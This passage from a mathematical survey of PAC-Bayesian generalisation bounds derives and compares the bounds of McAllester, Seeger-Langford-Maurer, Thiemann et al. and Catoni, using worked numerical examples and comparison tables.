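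Catoni argues that PAC-Bayesian analysis adds something essential to elementary union bounds. In a passage that Alquier quotes, he says that two families of results in his monograph, relative bounds and local bounds, "could hardly be obtained with the only help of union bounds". Relative bounds compare the risks of two predictors or posteriors directly, while local bounds use a prior that favours predictors with low true risk. Such a prior can have a density proportional to exp(−βR(h)) with respect to some P. It is legitimate because R(h) does not depend on the sample, but nobody can compute it, so Catoni has to bound the divergence from it using observable quantities. His statement is not a proof that union bounds could never give the same results. Because of the entropy term, though, the change of measure does give a better bound for a spread-out posterior than averaging the union bound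 does, even in a finite class with a fixed λ.

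## McAllester's bounds

PAC-Bayesian theory began as an attempt to give Bayesian learning a guarantee that holds even when the prior is bad. A Bayesian statistician can put knowledge of the problem into the prior, but the resulting error forecast is reliable only if the prior and the probability model are roughly right. A PAC guarantee holds for any data distribution, but the classical PAC guarantees treat all predictors in a class alike, so they cannot use such knowledge.

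Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) first connected PAC analysis with Bayesian estimation in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. They considered the size of the largest ball in parameter space whose points all fit the training data. A ball that is large relative to the parameter space indicates a low effective complexity. Guedj (2019) credits David McAllester with introducing PAC-Bayesian inequalities proper, building on remarks in that paper.

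McAllester presented the first of these bounds at the same conference a year later, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998). According to the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title (McAllester, 1999), the aim is to combine an informative prior with a guarantee that holds whenever the data are independent and identically distributed. The abstract also presents the theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension for predictors with continuous parameters.

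### Single predictors and sets of predictors

The simplest of the 1998 results is the weighted union bound for a countable class. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, interprets its ln(1/P(h)) term as the description length of h. Minimising the bound then balances description length against fit, much like choosing the single most probable hypothesis in Bayesian inference, but it protects against overfitting even if the prior is wrong. Andrew Barron had proved a similar bound on the expected risk in 1991, but it involved the unknown true risks of the predictors, so a learner could not compute it from a sample.

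The other 1998 results concern sets of predictors, and they already contain the main idea of the later theory. Take the zero-one loss, and let U be any set of predictors that make no errors on the sample, with P(U) > 0. The learner draws a predictor from U with probabilities proportional to the prior. This posterior Q is P restricted to U, as in Catoni's construction. Its density ratio to P is 1/P(U) throughout U, so the price ln(1/P(U)) is exactly KL(Q‖P), and the result also applies to continuous classes. (Alquier describes the original paper as confined to finite or countable sets, whereas its journal abstract says that the theorems cover an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary concept space.)

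A short modern proof gives a bound for such sets. A fixed predictor with risk R(h) makes no errors on n examples with probability (1 − R(h))ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nR(h)). Let V be the prior average of exp(nR(h)) over the predictors that fit the sample, counting the others as zero. Then E_S[V] ≤ 1, and by Markov's inequality V ≤ 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. On any such sample, every set U of error-free predictors satisfies

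exp(nR(Q)) ≤ E_Q[exp(nR(h))] ≤ V/P(U) ≤ 1/(δP(U)),

where the first step is Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms,

R(Q) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

McAllester's version has a further term that grows like ln n.

This applies directly to the Bayesian case. If the labels follow one of the predictors without noise, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each predictor by 1 if it fits all the labels and by 0 otherwise. The Bayesian posterior is then P conditioned on the set U of all consistent predictors, and P(U) is the probability that the Bayesian gave to the observed labels in advance. Suppose that one statistician's prior gives U a probability of e^−5 and another's gives it e^−200. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first statistician's posterior has a risk of at most 0.008 and the second's has a risk of at most 0.203. Both bounds are valid, even though the second prior was much worse.

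The 1998 paper also bounded the average risk over sets whose members make some errors. It did not yet allow posteriors other than the prior restricted to a set.

### The 1999 bound and its proof

McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, took that step. In the form that Alquier gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q simultaneously,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n − 1)).

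In the running example, the numerator is 20 + 3.0 + 17.3 + 8 ≈ 48.3, and the bound is 0.205. More than half of the numerator comes from the last two terms, which do not depend on the posterior.

The interest in averaging came from practice. Speech-recognition systems of the time predicted the next word by blending statistics on single words, pairs and three-word sequences, and the blend did much better than any one model selected from it. But the theorem is about a predictor drawn at random from Q, a procedure McAllester calls stochastic model selection. In 2003 McAllester still listed a better guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

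Let G(h) = |R(h) − R̂(h)| be the gap at predictor h. On most samples, the average of exp((2n − 1)G(h)²) under the prior P is below some limit K. McAllester's proof bounds the largest average of G that a posterior Q can have under this constraint. For a finite class, McAllester solved the maximisation approximately with Lagrange multipliers and found a maximum close to the Q-average of √(ln(Q(h)/P(h))/(2n)). He then used Jensen's inequality to move the average inside the root, where the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is the KL divergence.

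Robert Schapire suggested maximising the average of G² instead, which made the proof simpler and the theorem stronger. Put β = 2n − 1 and y(h) = G(h)². At the maximum, exp(βy(h)) must be proportional to Q(h)/P(h), and the limit K fixes the constant of proportionality, so

y(h) = (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln K)/β.

Averaging under Q gives exactly (KL(Q‖P) + ln K)/β. McAllester extends this to continuous classes by a limiting argument. The change-of-measure inequality holds with equality at the maximising y, so the optimisation is a proof of that inequality by calculus. Later authors cite the inequality instead of repeating the optimisation.

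### A cleaner derivation

The change of measure reduces the proof to bounding the exponential moment of the squared gap G(h)² for one fixed predictor h. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, gives P(G(h) ≥ s) ≤ 2exp(−2ns²).

The expectation of a non-negative variable is the integral of its tail probabilities. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, applies this to the exponential of the squared gap minus 1. The event exp((2n − 1)G²) − 1 > t is the same as G² > ln(1 + t)/(2n − 1), so

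E_S[exp((2n − 1)G(h)²)] ≤ 1 + ∫₀^∞ 2(1 + t)^(−2n/(2n−1)) dt = 1 + 2(2n − 1) = 4n − 1.

This is below 4n. It also explains the odd-looking 2n − 1. With 2n in the exponent the integrand would be 2/(1 + t), whose integral diverges, and subtracting 1 is enough to make it converge. (McAllester obtains 4n by integrating against a density whose total mass is 2 instead of 1. The result is correct all the same, because the extra mass only increases the integral.)

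The remaining steps are those of the common proof, with Z now the prior average of exp((2n − 1)G(h)²). With probability at least 1 − δ, Z is at most 4n/δ, and then for every Q,

(2n − 1)(R(Q) − R̂(Q))² ≤ E_Q[(2n − 1)G(h)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ).

Dividing by 2n − 1 and taking the root,

|R(Q) − R̂(Q)| ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ))/(2n − 1)).

In the running example, the right side is √(31.3/1,999) ≈ 0.125, so the risk is at most 0.175. The 2003 theorem is the same bound with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 rounded up to 2, so its numerator is KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2. The inequality also limits how far the risk can lie below the empirical risk. Audibert uses only one side of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives just the upper limit and replaces 4n with 2n.

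*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) gives a slightly sharper form, with 2n in the denominator and a quantity of at most 2√n in place of 4n. This form follows from the bound on the binary divergence by Pinsker's inequality.

| Version | Added to KL + ln(1/δ) | Denominator | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | (5/2) ln n + 8 ≈ 25.3 | 2n − 1 | 0.205 |
| McAllester, 2003 | ln n + 2 ≈ 8.9 | 2n − 1 | 0.176 |
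| Tail integral, both directions | ln(4n) ≈ 8.3 | 2n − 1 | 0.175 |
| Tail integral, upper limit only | ln(2n) ≈ 7.6 | 2n − 1 | 0.174 |
| Through Pinsker's inequality | ln(2√n) ≈ 4.1 | 2n | 0.166 |

### What the logarithm of n pays for

All of these figures are worse than the linear bound's 0.157 at λ = 400. But the linear bound needs λ fixed in advance, and 400 happens to be close to the best value for a divergence of 20. If training had produced a divergence of 200 with the same empirical risk, the linear bound with λ = 400 would have been 0.607, compared with 0.375 for the square-root bound with ln(4n/δ).

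The square-root bound adapts in this way because it covers every λ at once. If λ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4n − 2, the average of exp(λx) over λ is exp((2n − 1)x²). When x is the gap, the exponential moment of the squared gap is therefore an average, over all λ, of the moments that the linear bound uses one at a time. Applying Hoeffding's lemma inside that average gives a smaller limit, √(2n) instead of 4n, which gives 0.166 in the running example without using the binary divergence. A union bound over a grid can also cover many values of λ. Alquier notes that a geometric grid adds only a term of order ln ln n, so it gives a tighter bound for large enough n, but McAllester's bound has smaller constants and can be better for small samples.

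Audibert's comparison shows when McAllester's bound is tighter than a union bound for a finite class, despite its extra logarithm. Averaging the weighted union bound over Q also gives a square-root bound, but with the entropy of Q in place of McAllester's term in ln n. If that term is ln(4n), McAllester's bound is tighter when the entropy exceeds ln(4n). For n = 1,000 this threshold is about 8.3, the entropy of a posterior spread evenly over about 4,000 predictors. A posterior over prunings of a large decision tree can be spread more widely than this, because the tree can be pruned in exponentially many ways, and McAllester gives weighted mixtures of such prunings as a case where the new bound helps.

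### Near zero empirical risk

The margin in McAllester's bound depends on KL(Q‖P), n and δ but not on the empirical risk, so it is no smaller for a posterior that makes no training errors. If R̂(Q) were 0 in the running example, the bound would be 0.125. The bound for sets of consistent predictors, with ln(1/P(U)) also equal to 20, is 23.0/1,000 ≈ 0.023. McAllester's bound would need about 33,000 examples instead of 1,000 to reach 0.023, if the divergence stayed at 20.

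McAllester's bound is loose when the true risk is near zero because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the smaller fluctuations of the empirical risk in that case. For a fixed divergence, the gap between the bound and the empirical risk therefore shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the data would support a rate of 1/n.

McAllester lost the faster rate when he extended his bound from sets of consistent predictors to arbitrary posteriors, but a bound can have both the generality and the rate. Dekel and Dvijotham (2011), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis*, derive the square-root form and a second form from the same inequality. In the second form, the square-root term is multiplied by the square root of the empirical risk, so when the empirical risk is zero, only a term of order 1/n remains, up to a logarithm. Alquier considers this important for neural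 networks, which can often classify their training data perfectly.

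## The Seeger-Langford-Maurer bound

Using the binary divergence kl as the comparator in the general theorem avoids the looseness that Hoeffding's inequality causes near zero risk. The resulting bound covers arbitrary posteriors, as McAllester's does, and recovers the faster rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q simultaneously,

kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The right side, which we call b, is (20 + 7.14)/1,000 ≈ 0.0271 in the running example. The largest risk p with kl(0.05, p) ≤ b is 0.117, whereas the versions of McAllester's bound gave between 0.166 and 0.205.

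Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, credits the kl form to a 2001 technical report by Langford and Seeger. The version in that report has n + 1 in place of 2√n and applies only to the zero-one loss. A conference paper by Langford, Seeger and Megiddo (2001), *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, still used McAllester's square-root bound. Seeger (2002) contributed a much shorter proof, which the abstract of the journal version describes as an application of convex duality, here the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced n + 1 to 2√n and extended the result to all losses in [0, 1].

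Seeger wanted to apply the bound to Gaussian process classifiers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the classifier predicts with the sign of the function. The prior and posterior are distributions over an infinite-dimensional space, but Seeger showed that the divergence between them can be computed, because it equals the divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians, the prior and posterior distributions of the function's values at the n training inputs. Given those values, the rest of the function has the same distribution under P and Q, so this conditional distribution cancels from the density ratio.

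On a handwritten-digit task with 5,000 training examples, the resulting bounds were about 6 to 8 per cent for classifiers with a test error of about 2 per cent. A margin bound for support vector machines gave 16.28 on the same task, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Seeger still recommended such bounds only as "safety nets" alongside a more accurate criterion such as cross-validation.

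### The exponential moment under the zero-one loss

Since kl is jointly convex, the general theorem leaves only one thing to prove, that the moment term for Δ = kl is at most 2√n. Take a fixed predictor with risk r strictly between 0 and 1. It makes k errors on n examples with probability C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^{n−k}. From the definition of kl,

exp(n kl(k/n, r)) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^{n−k} / (r^k (1 − r)^{n−k}).

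The denominator cancels the powers of r in the probability, so the expected value is

E_S[exp(n kl(R̂(h), r))] = Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^{n−k},

with 0⁰ read as 1. The risk has disappeared from the right side.

Two examples show the cancellation. If r = 0.5, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 errors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the exponentials are 4, 1 and 4. If r = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the exponentials are about 1.23, 2.78 and 100. In both cases, multiplying each probability by its exponential gives 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5.

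The general proof replaces the unknown risk with the worst case over all r. For most comparators this loosens the bound, but for kl under the zero-one loss it costs nothing, because every r between 0 and 1 gives the same value. (At r = 0 or r = 1 the moment is 1.)

Each term of the sum is the probability of exactly k errors for a predictor whose risk happens to be k/n. No probability exceeds 1 and there are n + 1 terms, so the sum is at most n + 1, which is Seeger's constant. Langford reaches the same constant by another route. Take the inverse of the probability of the error count that actually occurred. Its expected value is exactly n + 1, because each possible count contributes its probability times the inverse of that probability. The Chernoff bound then shows that the inverse is at least exp(n kl). (At the last step of the proof the tutorial calls kl concave. It is convex, and Jensen's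 inequality for convex functions gives what the proof needs.)

Counting each term as 1 is wasteful. With n = 1,000 and k = 500, the term is the probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 fair flips, about 0.025. Maurer estimates the terms with Stirling's formula, by which n! lies between √(2πn)(n/e)^n and e^{1/(12n)} times that. The terms for k = 0 and k = n are each 1. For every k in between, the powers of n, k and e cancel, and the term is at most

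e^{1/(12n)} √(n/(2πk(n − k))).

It remains to add up 1/√(k(n − k)) for k from 1 to n − 1. This is a Riemann sum for the integral of 1/√(t(1 − t)) over the interval from 0 to 1. The substitution t = cos²θ shows that the integral is π, and Maurer shows that the sum never exceeds it. The whole moment is therefore at most

e^{1/(12n)} √(πn/2) + 2,

which is below 2√n for n ≥ 8. For smaller n one can evaluate the sums directly, and they too are at most 2√n.

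At n = 1,000, the exact sum is about 40.3, 2√n is 63.2 and Seeger's constant is 1,001. Their logarithms are 3.70, 4.15 and 6.91. In the running example, the upper bound on the risk is 0.121 with Seeger's constant and 0.117 with 2√n. Using the exact sum instead of 2√n lowers the bound by only another 0.0007.

Maurer's improvement looks larger when expressed as a change in the failure probability. An earlier version of the bound had ln(2n) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. With 10,000 examples, if the earlier version guarantees a limit with failure probability 1/100, Maurer's version guarantees the same limit with failure probability below 1/10,000.

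Maurer also proves that under the zero-one loss the moment is at least √n for n ≥ 2. The estimate 2√n is therefore at most twice the true value, and improving it could reduce b by at most (ln 2)/n. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step of the proof, and concludes that removing the √n, if it is possible, would need a quite different argument.

### Losses between 0 and 1

The bound also holds for losses that take values between 0 and 1. By Maurer's lemma, which the general theorem also uses, replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean cannot decrease the expected value of a convex function of the losses. Here the function is exp(n kl(x̄, r)), where x̄ is the average of the n losses. It is convex because x̄ is linear in the losses, kl is convex, and the exponential is convex and increasing. The moment for general losses is therefore at most the binomial sum, so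 the bound follows with the same constant.

The comparison with coin flips can be quite loose. A predictor whose loss is exactly 0.5 on every example has R̂(h) = R(h) on every sample, so its moment is 1, compared with about 40 for the coin flips at n = 1,000. Coin flips have the largest variance of all losses in [0, 1] with a given mean, and the kl bound allows for that variance even when the actual losses vary less. A bound that uses the measured variance can then be much tighter. *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (Tolstikhin and Seldin, 2013) derives such a bound.

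### Inverting kl

The theorem limits a divergence, so turning it into a limit on the risk takes a further calculation. For fixed q < 1, the derivative of kl(q, p) with respect to p is

(p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

This is positive for p > q, so kl(q, p) rises from 0 at p = q and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For each b there is therefore exactly one p ≥ q, for which the usual notation is kl⁻¹(q, b), with kl(q, p) = b. The bound on the risk becomes

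R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), b).

The divergence also rises as p falls below q, so the same event also gives a lower bound on the risk. In the running example, the empirical risk is 0.05 and the risk lies between 0.014 and 0.117. The interval extends further above the empirical risk than below it.

When the empirical risk is zero, kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p), so the inverse is 1 − e^{−b}. In the example of a million students' birthdays, a posterior spread over all tables that fit 1,000 sampled students had a divergence of 693 and a Gibbs risk of 0.4995. The linear bound gave 0.59. With b = 0.700, the kl bound gives 0.504, which is within 0.005 of the true risk.

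The kl bound is below 1 whenever the empirical risk is, so by the definition used so far it is never vacuous, but it can be too close to 1 to be useful. For a single network out of the 2^1,000,100 binary networks, with equal prior weights and no errors on 10,000 images, the bound is about 1 − e^{−69}.

For other values of q there is no formula, but the limit is easy to compute numerically. Bisection starts from an interval that contains the answer, such as the one from q to 1, and halves it repeatedly, locating the answer to within a millionth after twenty halvings. Seeger uses Newton's method, which follows the tangent to the curve kl(q, p) at the current p down to the height b and takes the value of p there as the next one. The curve is convex in p, so its tangents lie below it. If the starting point is above the answer, every later point is too, so stopping at any step gives a valid limit.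 Starting from 0.1665, the limit from Pinsker's inequality, the method produces 0.1224, 0.1174 and 0.1173.

A different tangent shows how the limit responds to training. Let p* = kl⁻¹(q, b). Differentiating the equation kl(q, p*) = b gives

∂p*/∂b = p*(1 − p*)/(p* − q), and ∂p*/∂q = L · ∂p*/∂b, where L = ln(p*(1 − q)/(q(1 − p*))).

In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) use these derivatives to train networks by gradient descent on the kl bound itself, without replacing it with an explicit formula. They generalise an equation that Germain and co-authors published in 2009 for one kind of Gaussian posterior, and remark that later researchers seem to have overlooked it.

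In the running example, ∂p*/∂b is about 1.54, ∂p*/∂q about 1.42 and L about 0.93. L is approximately the increase in KL(Q‖P) that offsets one fewer expected training error. If further training reduced the expected number of errors on the 1,000 examples from 50 to 49, the bound on the risk would fall only if KL(Q‖P) rose by less than about 0.93.

Because kl is jointly convex, kl⁻¹(q, b) is jointly concave in q and b, and a tangent plane to a concave function lies above it. The plane at the running example gives, for all Q,

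R(Q) ≤ 0.004 + 1.42 R̂(Q) + 1.54 b,

up to rounding. Any other tangent plane gives a limit of the same kind. All of them hold on the one event for which the kl bound holds, so choosing a plane after seeing the data carries no penalty. The further a posterior is from the point of tangency, the looser the limit. For a divergence of 200 and the same empirical risk, this plane gives 0.394 and exact inversion gives 0.306.

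### Explicit relaxations

Many papers replace kl with a simpler function, so that the limit on the risk has a formula. The usual choices all come from one integral. Since the derivative of kl(q, p) in p is known, for p ≥ q

kl(q, p) = ∫_q^p (t − q)/(t(1 − t)) dt.

The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a coin flip with success probability t. Replacing this variance with an overestimate makes the integral smaller, so solving the resulting inequality for p gives a valid but looser bound.

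No coin has a variance above 1/4. Putting 1/4 in the denominator gives Pinsker's inequality for coin flips, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and hence

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(b/2).

This is the sharpest of the square-root bounds given earlier, and its limit in the running example is 0.166. It overestimates the variance most when the risk is small. At t = 0.1, for example, the variance is 0.09, but the bound uses 0.25.

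A refined form of Pinsker's inequality uses t(1 − t) ≤ p instead, which holds throughout the range of integration. It gives kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), so that

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(2R(Q)b).

The unknown risk appears on both sides, but this is a quadratic inequality in √R(Q). Its solution is

R(Q) ≤ (√(R̂(Q) + b/2) + √(b/2))² = R̂(Q) + b + √(2R̂(Q)b + b²).

In the running example this is 0.136. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, which leads to a looser but more readable form,

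R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)b) + 2b.

Tolstikhin and Seldin give this version and credit it to McAllester. The limit is now 0.156, so more than half of the loss relative to 0.117 comes from splitting the root. (Alquier prints the same bound with 2n in place of n in the denominator of b. That does not follow from the inequality behind it. In the running example it would give 0.114, which is below the kl bound that it is supposed to relax.)

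The refined bound is sometimes looser than the older square-root bound from Pinsker's inequality. The two lower bounds on kl are equal at p = 1/4, so the solution of the quadratic is smaller than the Pinsker limit only when that solution is below 1/4. The readable form is smaller only when √R̂(Q) + √(2b) < 1/2. In the running example the left side is 0.457. At an empirical risk of 0.1 with the same b it is 0.549, and the square-root bound is better. García-Pérez and colleagues make this point against two surveys, including Alquier's, that describe the refined bound as better without qualification.

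### The PAC-Bayes-λ bound

The relaxations so far contain a square root of the empirical risk or of b, which makes them awkward to minimise over Q. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, remove the root by introducing a parameter they call λ. We write it as γ here because λ already denotes the inverse temperature of the linear bound.

They start from the refined inequality R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(2R(Q)b). For any γ > 0, √(xy) ≤ (γx + y/γ)/2. With x = R(Q) and y = 2b this gives

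R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ γR(Q)/2 + b/γ.

Collecting the terms in R(Q) and dividing by 1 − γ/2, which is positive when γ < 2, yields the PAC-Bayes-λ bound:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − γ/2) + b/(γ(1 − γ/2)), for all Q and all γ in (0, 2) simultaneously.

The learner may choose γ after seeing the data, whereas λ in the linear bound must be fixed beforehand. This is possible because γ enters only after the kl bound has been proved, through an inequality that holds for all numbers. The drawback is a looser bound, because of the ln(2√n) already included in b.

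For a given posterior the best choice is

γ = 2/(√(2R̂(Q)/b + 1) + 1).

The best γ never exceeds 1 and equals 1 when the empirical risk is zero. In the running example it is 0.632, which gives a limit of 0.136. This exactly matches the solution of the quadratic, because the linear estimate of √(xy) equals √(xy) at the best γ. The choice of γ does not need to be very precise, since γ = 0.5 gives 0.139 and γ = 1 gives 0.154, although γ = 0.25 gives 0.181.

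For fixed γ, the bound is a constant times R̂(Q), plus a constant times KL(Q‖P), plus a term that does not depend on Q. Since R̂(Q) is linear in Q and KL(Q‖P) is convex in Q, the bound is convex in Q, unlike the kl bound. It is also convex in γ for fixed Q, so a learner can minimise it by updating Q and γ in turn.

### Sharper formulas

García-Pérez and colleagues improve on the explicit forms in two ways. The first amounts to a tighter upper bound on the variance t(1 − t). For t between q and p, t ≤ p and 1 − t ≤ 1 − q, so t(1 − t) ≤ p(1 − q). This replaces b with c = (1 − R̂(Q))b in the solution of the quadratic and lowers the limit from 0.136 to 0.133.

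Their other formula simply halves the last term of Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)b) + b.

A short proof uses the same integral. Estimating t(1 − t) by t inside it, and not by the constant p, gives

kl(q, p) ≥ p − q − q ln(p/q).

The inequality 1 + ln s ≤ √(2s − 1) holds for s ≥ 1 because the two sides are equal at s = 1 and the right side grows at least as fast as the left after that. With s = p/q, the lower bound on kl becomes p − √(2pq − q²), and solving for p gives the formula. In the running example the limit is 0.129, the closest to exact inversion of any formula here.

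The table compares the limits at three empirical risks, with b ≈ 0.0271 throughout.

| Limit on R(Q), with R̂ for R̂(Q) | R̂ = 0 | R̂ = 0.05 | R̂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion, kl⁻¹(R̂, b) | 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.413 |
| R̂ + √(2R̂b) + b | 0.027 | 0.129 | 0.455 |
| R̂ + c + √(2R̂c + c²), c = (1 − R̂)b | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.427 |
| PAC-Bayes-λ at its best γ, R̂ + b + √(2R̂b + b²) | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.458 |
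| Refined Pinsker, R̂ + √(2R̂b) + 2b | 0.054 | 0.156 | 0.482 |
| Pinsker, R̂ + √(b/2) | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.416 |

At an empirical risk of 0.3, the plain Pinsker form is the tightest of the formulas because the Bernoulli variance is close to 1/4. There is little reason to use any of the formulas just to report a number, since exact inversion takes a few lines of code and never gives a looser bound. The formulas are useful for minimising the bound and for seeing how it depends on n.

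### From 1/√n to 1/n

In the refined Pinsker form, as in the second bound of Dekel and Dvijotham, the square-root term √(2R̂(Q)b) vanishes when the empirical risk is zero. The remaining term, 2b, shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if KL(Q‖P) stays fixed as n grows. At a fixed positive empirical risk, the square-root term eventually dominates, and the gap between the bound and the empirical risk shrinks like 1/√n.

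The two terms are equal when R̂(Q) = 2b, that is, when the expected number of training errors is twice KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). In the running example this threshold is about 54 errors and the posterior makes 50, so the two terms are nearly equal.

Exact inversion gives the same two rates. The next table lists the gap between the limit and the empirical risk for a divergence of 20. The Pinsker gap does not depend on the empirical risk.

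| n | kl bound, R̂(Q) = 0 | kl bound, R̂(Q) = 0.05 | Pinsker form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0268 | 0.0673 | 0.1165 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0181 | 0.0376 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0055 | 0.0121 |

With no training errors, ten times as much data reduces the gap by a factor of about 9.5. At an empirical risk of 0.05, the first tenfold increase reduces it by a factor of 3.7 and the second by 3.3, approaching √10 ≈ 3.2. At this risk, the kl bound's gap is still smaller than the Pinsker form's, by a factor of 1/(2√(R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q)))) ≈ 2.3 for large n.

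The bound converges at the rate 1/n only if the number of training errors stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, as the sample grows. Tolstikhin and Seldin write that it converges at this rate when the loss is zero or small compared with 1/√n, but the second condition is not sufficient. An empirical risk that falls like n^−0.6 is small compared with 1/√n, yet the bound cannot fall faster than n^−0.6 because it is at least as large as the empirical risk.

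The divergence also has to stay bounded, which it rarely does in practice. A larger sample usually supports a more concentrated posterior, and Maurer calls a divergence that grows faster than ln n the generic case in machine learning. With no training errors, the bound then shrinks like KL(Q‖P)/n, so if the divergence grows in proportion to √n, the rate is again 1/√n.

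## Catoni's bounds

The kl bound adds ln(2√n) to the divergence. Catoni's bounds avoid this term, but they contain a number λ that the learner must choose before seeing the data. Two different results are called "Catoni's bound", and Alquier presents both. The first is the linear bound, which Alquier takes essentially from a preprint earlier than Catoni's 2007 monograph. The second is Theorem 1.2.6 of the monograph. With the best λ for the running example, the linear bound gives 0.157 and the second gives 0.111.

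### The linear bound

Hoeffding's lemma limits the moment term of the linear comparator to exp(λ²/(8n)), and the general theorem then gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Raising λ increases the second term and reduces the third. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))),

where the limit becomes R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This is Hoeffding's bound for a fixed predictor with the divergence added to ln(1/δ). For the running example the best λ is 429, and the two terms are 0.054 each.

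(For a finite class of M predictors, Alquier prints the best λ as √(8n/ln(M/δ)). The logarithm should multiply 8n, not divide it. With M = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the correct value is 247, which gives a margin of 0.062. The printed formula gives 32 and a margin of 0.238.)

Choosing λ too large or too small by a factor of t multiplies the sum of the two terms by (t + 1/t)/2. An error of a factor of 2 raises the limit from 0.157 to 0.184, so a rough guess at λ is good enough, but a factor of 10 raises it to 0.59.

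### The exact moment of a coin flip

Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of 1/4 whatever the risk. Under the zero-one loss there is no need for this estimate, because the exponential moment of a coin flip has a simple formula. Write β = λ/n. If a fixed predictor h has risk r, the mean of exp(−β × loss) on one example is 1 − r + re^(−β). By independence,

E_S[exp(−nβR̂(h))] = (1 − r(1 − e^(−β)))ⁿ.

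The matching comparator has a first term that cancels the right side:

C_β(q, p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq.

C_β is jointly convex because it is linear in q and the negative logarithm of a linear function of p is convex. The mean of exp(nC_β(R̂(h), r)) is exactly 1 for every r and every n, so the moment term I_Δ(n) is 1 and its logarithm disappears from the general theorem.

Write a for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.0230 in the running example. The general theorem gives C_β(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ a, and solving for R(Q) gives the bound: for any β > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q simultaneously,

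R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−βR̂(Q) − a))/(1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 1, the numerator is 1 − e^(−0.0730) ≈ 0.0704 and the denominator is 0.6321, so the limit is 0.1114.

The bound also holds for other losses in [0, 1], because the moment is at most 1 for them by Maurer's lemma. The examples can have different distributions, as Catoni allows, because the logarithm is concave.

The next table compares the two bounds at the same λ.

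| λ | Linear bound | Theorem 1.2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| 429 | 0.157 | 0.125 |
| 861 | 0.184 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.198 | 0.111 |
| 2,000 | 0.311 | 0.134 |

The second bound is always at least as tight as the linear one. For a coin flip with mean p, Hoeffding's lemma gives −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) ≥ βp − β²/8, and replacing the left side with the right turns the second bound into the linear one. This loosens the bound considerably when the risk is small. For a predictor with risk 0.11 and λ = 429, the logarithm of the mean of exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) is 8.1, while Hoeffding's lemma gives an upper bound of 23.0.

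Before the monograph, Catoni estimated the moment with an inequality of Bernstein's type, which takes some account of the smaller variance. In the version that Audibert records, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ (βR̂(Q) + a)/(1 + 2β − e^β),

for β small enough to make the denominator positive. At its best λ, about 490, it gives 0.137. Catoni writes that keeping the exact moment "provides simpler and tighter results".

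Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, the exact bound also has a looser version that is linear in both the empirical risk and the divergence:

R(Q) ≤ (βR̂(Q) + a)/(1 − e^(−β)).

The best β now gives 0.1144, so this simplification costs little when the risk is small. (Alquier's tutorial has e^β in place of e^(−β) here, which would make the limit on the risk negative.)

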